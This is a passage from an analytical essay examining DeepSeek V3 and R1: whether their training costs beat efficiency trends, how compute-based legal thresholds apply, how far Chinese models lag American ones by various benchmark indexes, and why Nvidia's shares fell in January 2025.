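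He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about four each year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should have become three to four times cheaper. But he thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, and that closing the gap would take about twice the computing. He therefore expected a model like V3 to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

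Amodei said Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. On his assumptions, V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than eight times V3's $5.6 million, or about $45 million. Other reasonable assumptions change that threshold a lot.

| Fall in cost per year | Months between the models | Extra computing V3 would need to match Sonnet | Expected saving | V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
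| 4 times | 12 | 2 times | 8 times | $45 million |
| 4 times | 7–10 | 2 times | 4.5–6.3 times | $25–35 million |
| 4 times | 7–10 | none | 2.2–3.2 times | $13–18 million |
| 2.8 times | 7–10 | 2 times | 3.7–4.8 times | $20–27 million |
| 10 times | 7–10 | 2 times | 8–14 times | $43–76 million |

The shorter interval comes from Amodei's own essay. He counted from Sonnet's training to the date of writing, but he also wrote that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December and that the American models were seven to ten months older. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he put the interval at six months to a year. If the cost of a model falls fourfold each year, it only halves in six months.

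The assumption about quality matters even more. Amodei put V3 behind Sonnet by a factor of two, which he called "quite generous" to V3. DeepSeek's own tests put V3 well ahead of Sonnet in competition mathematics and behind it in fixing real software, so the factor depends on which skills are counted. If the two models were equally good and costs fell by a factor of four each year, V3 beat the trend at any training cost for Sonnet that fits "a few $10M's".

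Amodei had a stake in the comparison, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend export controls that he had urged Washington to strengthen a few weeks earlier. He also declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders can't complete the calculation. If Sonnet cost between $20 million and $50 million, his fourfold rate and factor of two put V3 within about a factor of two of the trend, either ahead or behind. Without the factor of two, V3 would be up to four times ahead. Either gap is far smaller than the one between $6 million and billions that alarmed investors.

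General progress can't account for V3's elevenfold cost advantage over Llama 3.1 405B. Five months of progress at Amodei's rate would cut costs by a factor of 1.8, and even a fiftyfold yearly fall would cut them by a factor of only five. Llama 3.1 405B was an expensive model for its date, and DeepSeek was more efficient than Meta.

Press concluded from his cost estimate that DeepSeek's architecture "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws". But he noted that his formulas don't directly concern performance, so they can't show whether V3's quality was unusual for its cost.

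### How fast efficiency improves

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that several well-known estimates put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at a factor of three or four. Later work gives a much wider range.

Some researchers compare released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale using 38 benchmarks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro. Other researchers train small models with old and new methods and measure the difference. Gundlach and colleagues did this, as did Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the field and adds a best guess.

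| Source | Fall per year in the computing needed for a given performance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10 times (2 to 50) | Judgement after a review, including post-training |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | Released models |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 times | Released models; 7.5 times between two periods about 19 months apart |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Small experiments, extrapolated to larger models |
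| Dwarkesh Patel and Han | 1.6 times | Small experiments |

The range in Ho and colleagues' estimate shows how little data there is. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, they had to know how much a model improves when only its computing grows. Developers rarely publish several sizes of a model trained in the same way, so they relied on three generations of Meta's Llama. Two generations implied a yearly gain of four or five times, and the third implied 20 times. Ho and colleagues also assumed that new methods help small and large training runs equally, because they had too little data to test this.

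Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption and found that it fails for the most important change of the past decade. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about eight times less computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they attributed 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Both changes help more as training runs grow.

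If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a company with a large cluster gets more out of a published method than one with a small cluster. V3's run was about 250 times as large as the 2023 budget they used, so DeepSeek had ample computing to benefit from methods that work better at scale. But Epoch AI points out that their findings extrapolate from small runs across five orders of magnitude.

Their results also undermine the idea that efficiency improves at a single yearly rate. Suppose developers build ever larger transformers with mixtures of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with size, but it doesn't grow relative to dense transformers, where the advantage stays at about twofold. Amodei's fourfold rate measures the industry's progress from an older baseline, so it may be a poor guide to how much another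 year of work would improve the models of early 2024.

Better text may have contributed more than better model designs. Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained small models with each combination of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in the models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Beren Millidge made the same argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he named multi-head latent attention among recent signs that large laboratories were adopting bigger design changes. Patel and Han cautioned that careful selection of text may matter less for large models. They also thought that many design changes, including the mixture of experts, were valuable mainly because they let developers use more computing.

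The unexplained part of DeepSeek's advantage over Llama could therefore come from training text that DeepSeek never published. That text may include other models' answers, and V3's computing total doesn't include the computing used to generate them.

### How much depends on the developer

Mertens and colleagues estimated each developer's efficiency after adjusting for computing and release date. They found that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. DeepSeek's figure is surprisingly low for a company famous for efficiency, but there are good reasons not to treat these estimates as a ranking. DeepSeek's figure averages all of its models in the data and is based on one multiple-choice test. Microsoft's Phi models are small and rely heavily on synthetic text from other models, and the estimate doesn't count the computing used to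 generate that text. For a mixture-of-experts model, the result also depends on whether the researcher counts all the parameters or only the active ones.

Differences within a single company were nearly as large. Among the ten main developers, models near the top turned computing into test scores 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom, after adjusting for each company's average. An elevenfold gap between V3 and one Meta model is well within that variation. Estimates of a model's ability based on its computing alone are likely to have errors of this size.

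Yet Mertens and colleagues also found that computing explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The best model was Meta's Llama 2 70B early in their data and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end. They estimated that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress or the advantage they estimated for any single developer.

That growth figure looks too high. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so 5,000 times as many would be 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Epoch AI's widest estimate of GPT-4.5's cluster and training time implies only about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. With the lower number, computing would explain somewhat less of the improvement, though probably still most of it. The finding supports the weak claim, that more computing yields more capability among equally efficient developers. It doesn't support the claim that a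 given level of capability requires a fixed minimum of computing, and V3 is strong evidence against that claim.

### Why cheaper training helps leaders too

Even if DeepSeek could match older American models for a fraction of the cost, it doesn't follow that large clusters had lost their value. A year before V3, Pilz, Heim and Brown explained why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They adapted the access effect and the performance effect from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which described both for training data.

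In their model, performance depends on how much a developer invests and how much performance each dollar buys. Suppose one company can spend $5 million on a training run and another can spend $50 million, and efficiency then improves fourfold. The smaller company can now train a model that used to cost $20 million, which is the access effect. The larger company can train one that would have cost $200 million, which is the performance effect, and it still has ten times as much effective computing as the smaller company.

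A new ability therefore appears first at the company with the most computing, then at companies with moderate budgets, and eventually among individuals. Amodei, who works at a leading company, likewise said that developers put the savings into smarter models and keep spending as much or more.

One condition that Pilz and colleagues set for this conclusion is that performance has no ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so later gains in efficiency only helped others catch up. Many benchmarks have a similar ceiling, so a follower can match a leader who is already near the maximum score while remaining behind on harder work.

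Both companies must also have access to the improvement. Pilz and colleagues expected any inequality to favour the leaders, who hire the best researchers and keep their methods secret. DeepSeek instead published its methods, so richer companies could use them on larger clusters. Nobody could do the same with the unpublished methods of OpenAI or Anthropic. Publishing also put the leaders at a disadvantage, because anyone can download V3's weights and get its abilities without paying for any training.

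V3 fits the access effect well, but it fits less well with the assumption that followers are at best as efficient as leaders, since DeepSeek was much more efficient than Meta, a far richer company. A follower that is several times as efficient can make up for having several times less computing power until its rivals adopt the same methods.

### Legal thresholds based on computing

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer supervision. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

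| Model | Training compute | Compared with the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> | Compared with the former US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.8 times as much | About two-fifths |
| V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | One third | One thirtieth |

The European presumption is meant to identify the most capable models. It covers Llama 3.1 405B but not V3, even though the two predict text about equally well. R1's further training added too little computing to bring it under the presumption either.

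Ordinary progress is enough to produce this result. European negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in December 2023. If the computing needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year, performance that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations then would take 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> a year later, almost exactly what V3 used. If it falls by a factor of ten, the same performance would take 10<sup>24</sup>.

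The European law allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results and the number of users, and can change the threshold as algorithms improve. The Act also counts computing spent on generating synthetic data, which makes it harder for developers to stay below the threshold by moving work out of the main training run. In guidelines published in July 2025, six months after R1, the Commission kept the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

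President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so the reporting rule ended before anyone could revise it. California still used the same figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in its September 2025 law on frontier models, and included computing used for later fine-tuning. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. V3's reported cost was just over that limit, but a regulator would still have had to show that DeepSeek had distilled V3 from a frontier model.

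Critics had objected to these thresholds before V3 existed. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year, but only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. V3 supports Hooker's objection to a fixed threshold. It weakens the case for a first filter less, provided that regulators can also examine models below the threshold.

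Pilz and colleagues' argument suggests that if dangerous abilities first appear in the models that use the most computing, a high computing threshold can still catch the companies likely to discover them, but not the followers who later reproduce them with less. They therefore recommended that governments require large developers to test for dangerous abilities and share what they find, and use the time before those abilities spread to prepare defences.

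## How close the models came to the American frontier

The low training cost of V3 and R1 was surprising only if the models were nearly as good as expensive American ones. The obvious comparison for R1 was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in full in December 2024. DeepSeek quoted scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six, a nearly even split. Epoch AI still thought o1 was probably a little better overall, because developers tend to publish results that favor their own models.

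DeepSeek doesn't seem to have inflated its scores. When US government testers ran R1 on the science test GPQA, it scored 72.6, slightly more than the 71.5 DeepSeek had reported. OpenAI and Google had both released reasoning models before R1. Google's experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, came out a month earlier.

### Turning scores into months

A capability lag can mean either the time since the leaders first had a model as good as the follower's best one today, or the time the follower will need to match the leaders' best model today. Nobody can know the second length of time until the follower has caught up to that model. Published estimates usually give the first.

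To measure how far Chinese models lag American ones, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, Epoch finds the best Chinese model available and the most recent leading American model that scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that American model came out.

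R1 scores 139.3 on this index. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores 136.6, and the full o1 scores 142.7. The two American models were released three months apart, so R1's estimated lag depends on how one treats a score that falls between theirs.

| Way of measuring R1's lag | Lag |
|---|---|
| Since the release of o1, the next better model | 1.1 months |
| Since the point between the two releases that fits R1's score | 2.9 months |
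| Since the release of o1-mini, the last leading model that R1 matched | 4.3 months |

Epoch AI uses the last method, and four months is the shortest lag in its series.

All three numbers exclude o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, but didn't release it to the public until April 2025. It scores 146.8, more than seven points above R1. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven points is about six months of progress. R1 came close to the frontier if only public releases count, but people inside OpenAI could already see a much larger gap.

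Chinese models took longer to pass o3. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that none had yet done so. According to Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's public release and 13 months after OpenAI announced it.

Amodei's estimate that V3 lagged by seven to ten months, which BGR quotes, compares training dates. The lag is shorter by release date. V3 scores about 133 on Epoch AI's index, above the original Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six months earlier.

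Epoch AI also estimated at the time that DeepSeek was around six months behind, based on a comparison of V3 with models from the leading American laboratories. That was a guess about its lag in algorithmic efficiency, which is different from the lag in scores, though the two figures happen to agree.

### What a low price shows about cost

R1 cost customers $2.20 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $60. The price of a token has no fixed relation to the cost of training, because a company has already paid for the training by the time it sells access to a model, and it can set any price that customers will accept. Many people nonetheless took the 27-fold difference as further evidence that DeepSeek had built its model for very little.

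A token's price doesn't even show what it costs to produce. R1 is V3 with further training, so a token from either model takes about the same amount of computing, apart from the extra work caused by R1's longer answers. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek's list price for V3's output was $1.10 per million tokens, half its price for R1, and a temporary discount cut V3's price to about $0.30.

Epoch AI thought that most of the price difference between R1 and o1 came from OpenAI's large profit margins, with DeepSeek selling at close to cost. In February 2025, however, DeepSeek reported a theoretical profit margin of 545%. That figure supports the claim about OpenAI's margins but suggests that DeepSeek, at least on paper, also charged well above cost.

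Customers also care about the price of a finished task, which depends on how many tokens a model uses. US government testers found in September 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 they compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 Pro cost more than twice as much for new input, 23% less for output, and a fifth as much for input stored from an earlier step. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

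### The US government's evaluations

The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results "languish[ed] internally". CAISI's first public evaluation of DeepSeek came eight months later.

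NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering ability, security and censorship. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best at the time, on almost every test of ability. In software engineering and cybersecurity, it solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI did not estimate DeepSeek's lag in months.

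In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released the month before. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. The scores cover a year of Chinese progress.

| Test | R1 (January 2025) | V3.1 (August 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
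| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

On general knowledge, R1 was within three points of GPT-5, which came out seven months later. But on Cybench, GPT-5 solved more than four times as many tasks as R1. China's lag would look much smaller in an average of the first three tests than in an average of the last three.

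CAISI (2026) first estimated the gap in months on 1 May 2026, when it put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held out, meaning that the questions were not public and DeepSeek could not have trained on them. These were ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

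CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro's ability was similar to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

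DeepSeek's own results gave a lag about six months shorter than CAISI's estimate. According to CAISI, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
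| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 average 88% and 87% on the first six tests. If CAISI had used only those tests, it would have agreed with DeepSeek. The rest of the gap comes from the last three tests. CAISI gave each field equal weight, and two of the three were the only tests V4 Pro took in their fields, so those two make up about half of its overall result.

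### How far to trust the eight months

Giving three tests so much weight is the best reason to doubt CAISI's number. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on only some of the cybersecurity tasks and estimated the rest of that score from the model of ability and difficulty. That model assumes that a single ability explains success at everything from geometry to hacking, which fits V4 Pro's uneven results badly. PortBench has to stay secret, so outsiders can't inspect it.

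CAISI also has an institutional interest. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and in 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented CAISI's results as proof that "American AI dominates".

Still, CAISI took precautions that DeepSeek did not. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and repeated one of DeepSeek's published results to check its own setup for mistakes. Every leading model now scores above 90% on the mathematics tests on which V4 Pro did well, so those tests are nearly useless for measuring a gap, and harder tests deserve more weight.

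Epoch AI says that open-weight models, which include nearly all leading Chinese models, tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. This doesn't fully explain V4 Pro's poor results, since the cybersecurity test on which it did so badly is public.

Epoch AI's index gives some independent support. Kimi K2.6, which came out in the same month as V4 Pro, scores 151.6 on it. This is slightly above GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old.

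An estimated lag in months can also shift when the tests change. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, had about the same ability as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity alone, the lag was four months. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests that CAISI reported for both, and GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only in cybersecurity. Between the two assessments, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, and added a new cybersecurity test. It also gave the models a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems, without which scores were 5–10% lower. Some of the apparent two-month gain over V4 Pro may therefore come from changes in the testing.

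### Kimi K3 and the estimates of late 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 restarted the argument over the gap between Chinese and American models. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, a public leaderboard. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

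The most careful estimate of K3's lag in months came from a pseudonymous newsletter writer, scaling01 (2026), whose *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* applied the same backward-looking method to two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming tasks. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

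Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations in April, doesn't affect either figure, because both depend on the last American model that K3 matched. scaling01 extended the trends and estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview about nine to 11 months after its launch. That forecast uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview, but British and American government testers also found K3 well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, though better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

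Leaderboard gaps, measured in per cent, look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3%. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores on those tests rise. V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 16 points behind on PortBench, although the time between the two models' releases was the same in both cases.

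By late November some observers expected the gap to widen again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and the American crackdown on distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued that the present lag doesn't show how quickly Chinese developers would catch up if American companies slowed down, because part of what Chinese models can do comes from smuggled chips and the outputs of American models.

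### The earlier estimates were too long

| Model and date | Lag | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 7–10 months | Amodei, training dates |
| V3, December 2024 | About 6 months | Epoch AI, comparison with American models |
| R1, January 2025 | About 4 months | Epoch AI's index, release dates |
| Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI's index |
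| Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Epoch AI's index |
| V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months | DeepSeek's benchmarks, according to CAISI |
| V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI, nine benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI, nine benchmarks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01, preliminary Epoch AI index |

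In May 2024, Schmidt estimated the lag at two or three years, roughly twice the longest of these lags and four times the average. That same month, a Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index for the first time, 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The estimate of at least two or three years that Toner and colleagues heard from Chinese researchers in June 2023 is harder to judge. If the researchers meant the time China would need to match GPT-4, they were wrong by more than a year, since China took another 11 months. If they meant that Chinese models were then as good as American ones from 2020 or 2021, we can't check the claim against Epoch AI's index, because its data begin in January 2023.

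The early assessments were right that the United States was ahead. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led Epoch AI's index was American.

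## Why Nvidia's shares fell and what the fall showed

DeepSeek published its $5.576 million cost figure for V3 on 27 December 2024. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. The investors who sold reasoned that if a capable model could be built at low cost, the world might need fewer chips than they had thought. This reversed the reasoning of analysts who had counted China's chips to judge its AI capability.

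### From the report to the sell-off

R1 came out on Monday 20 January, when American stock markets were closed. AI shares did not fall that week, and on Wednesday they rose sharply after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT on Sunday 26 January as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The same day, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment".

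The best contemporary account of the Monday is the Reuters report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025), which is the source for most of the changes below. The changes for Amazon and Meta come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by a Bank of Italy economist, and Apple's comes from Morningstar's *AI stock rout*.

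| Company | Main link to AI | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Equipment for data centres | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing, backer of Stargate | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | Cloud computing and its own models | −4.2% |
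| Microsoft | Cloud computing, backer of OpenAI | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Its own models, for its own products | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

Some outlets, including Channels TV in *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025), put Nvidia's loss at $589 billion. Chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI together lost more than $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025).

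Shares in companies that supply data centres fell the most, while Meta and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips in enormous numbers, gained slightly. This pattern fits a belief among investors that AI would become cheaper and that its users would keep money they had expected to pay to suppliers. If investors had lost faith in AI itself, shares in Meta and Amazon should have fallen too.

### Fewer chips per task, or more tasks

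Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's success "could mean less demand for chips", along with less need for new power plants and large data centres. Whether it does depends on two quantities:

chip demand = computing per task × number of tasks

The total computing used for AI equals the computing per task times the number of tasks. DeepSeek had lowered the computing per task. The number of tasks would normally rise as AI got cheaper, but the equation alone doesn't determine by how much. If computing per task fell to a tenth, total computing would fall only if the number of tasks grew less than tenfold.

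| | Before | Demand falls | Demand rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per task | 100 units | 10 units | 10 units |
| Number of tasks | 1 million | 3.2 million | 20 million |
| Total computing | 100 million units | 32 million units | 200 million units |

If each task needs a tenth of the computing, total computing stays the same only if the number of tasks rises tenfold. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly the number of tasks responds to price. If the price of a task falls in proportion to the computing it needs, and ε is constant, a tenfold fall multiplies the number of tasks by 10<sup>ε</sup>, so chip demand grows whenever ε is greater than 1. In the table, ε is 0.5 in the falling case and 1.3 in the rising case.

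People who thought investors were wrong to sell often cited the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheap power made it worth using engines for many more things. Applied to chips, this is a claim that ε is above 1.

There are good reasons to doubt, as a general rule, Jevons's claim that greater efficiency raises total use. Drivers of more efficient cars tend to drive somewhat further but still burn less fuel, and energy economists find partial rebounds of this kind more often than an increase in total use. A developer can also adopt a more efficient method in weeks, while its customers may need years to find new uses for the result, so a chipmaker could have a bad year or two even if Jevons turned out to be right. And Nvidia might not supply the extra chips, or might not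 make the same profit on them.

The case for an elasticity of at least 1 is fairly strong for training. A developer that still spends its whole budget when training gets cheaper has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it buys a better model with the same money. Amodei said that leading companies do this or spend even more. Final training runs were also a small part of total computing costs, only 7% of OpenAI's in 2024 by Epoch AI's estimates. To reduce chip demand much, DeepSeek's methods would also have had to cut the cost of experiments and of serving customers.

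R1's long chains of reasoning also increased the computing needed per task. Nvidia made this point in its response to the sell-off, praising R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", meaning the use of more computing while a model answers, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was right that reasoning models need more chips per question.

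### Why the selling came a month late

The $5.576 million figure was already public in December. In an efficient market, public information moves prices at once, so either Nvidia's shares were too expensive for a month or new information arrived in late January.

R1 itself was new, and the December figure mattered more because R1 performed nearly as well as o1. But R1 had been available for four full trading days before the fall, and AI shares rallied on the second of those days.

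The app's rise fits the dates better. But it is weak evidence about chips, since millions of people using a free chatbot will need more computing, not less. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust Company, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, made a similar objection. He said DeepSeek competed with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, while "the real money in AI" was in chips for data centres. The app's popularity did show investors that ordinary users liked the model, which a company's own benchmark scores could not. A week of outside testing also gave investors evidence that didn't come from the company. Taboga attributes the delay to adoption data and independent analyses, which had begun to circulate by 24 January.

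Attention may have mattered more than any of this information. Zhao shows that Google searches for DeepSeek in the United States jumped on the day of R1's release, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) describes a similar delay, with machine-learning specialists reacting immediately and the wider public a week later. But searches peaked the day after the crash, so the fall must have caused some of the attention.

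I find no single one of these explanations sufficient.

It is plausible that specialists knew the figure in December, R1 made it matter, and the app brought it to the attention of investors who did not read technical reports.

### What the event studies found

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement is due to a piece of news. The researcher predicts each share's daily return from the market's movement and subtracts the prediction from the actual return. The sum of these daily differences is the cumulative abnormal return.

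Zhao calculated abnormal returns for American listed companies from 21 to 28 January, using a standard model that adjusts for factors including company size and share price relative to book value. The main sample excluded AI developers and their hardware suppliers, and Zhao divided the remaining companies by whether their managers had mentioned generative AI in earnings calls during 2023 and 2024. Companies that had mentioned it gained about 1.2% relative to those that had not, a difference worth roughly $200 billion across 733 firms. AI developers and their suppliers had an abnormal return of −4.6%.

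The gains were larger for companies short of money and for those with secrets to protect, as one would expect if investors valued a free model that companies could run on their own machines. The gains also did not reverse over the following month. This supports the idea that investors expected value to move from AI's suppliers to its users, although the estimated gain was only about a third of what Nvidia alone lost in a day.

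The choice of date is a weakness in these studies. Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), who studied technology companies in the Nasdaq 100, used 20 January, which was also the day of President Trump's inauguration. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which examines 29 model releases, lists R1's release on 20 January and its "market recognition" on 27 January as separate events. A researcher who picks the second date because prices moved then is certain to find a reaction. The study of 29 releases also found that shares with high exposure to AI usually did better than others around major releases, so the fall after R1 was unusual.

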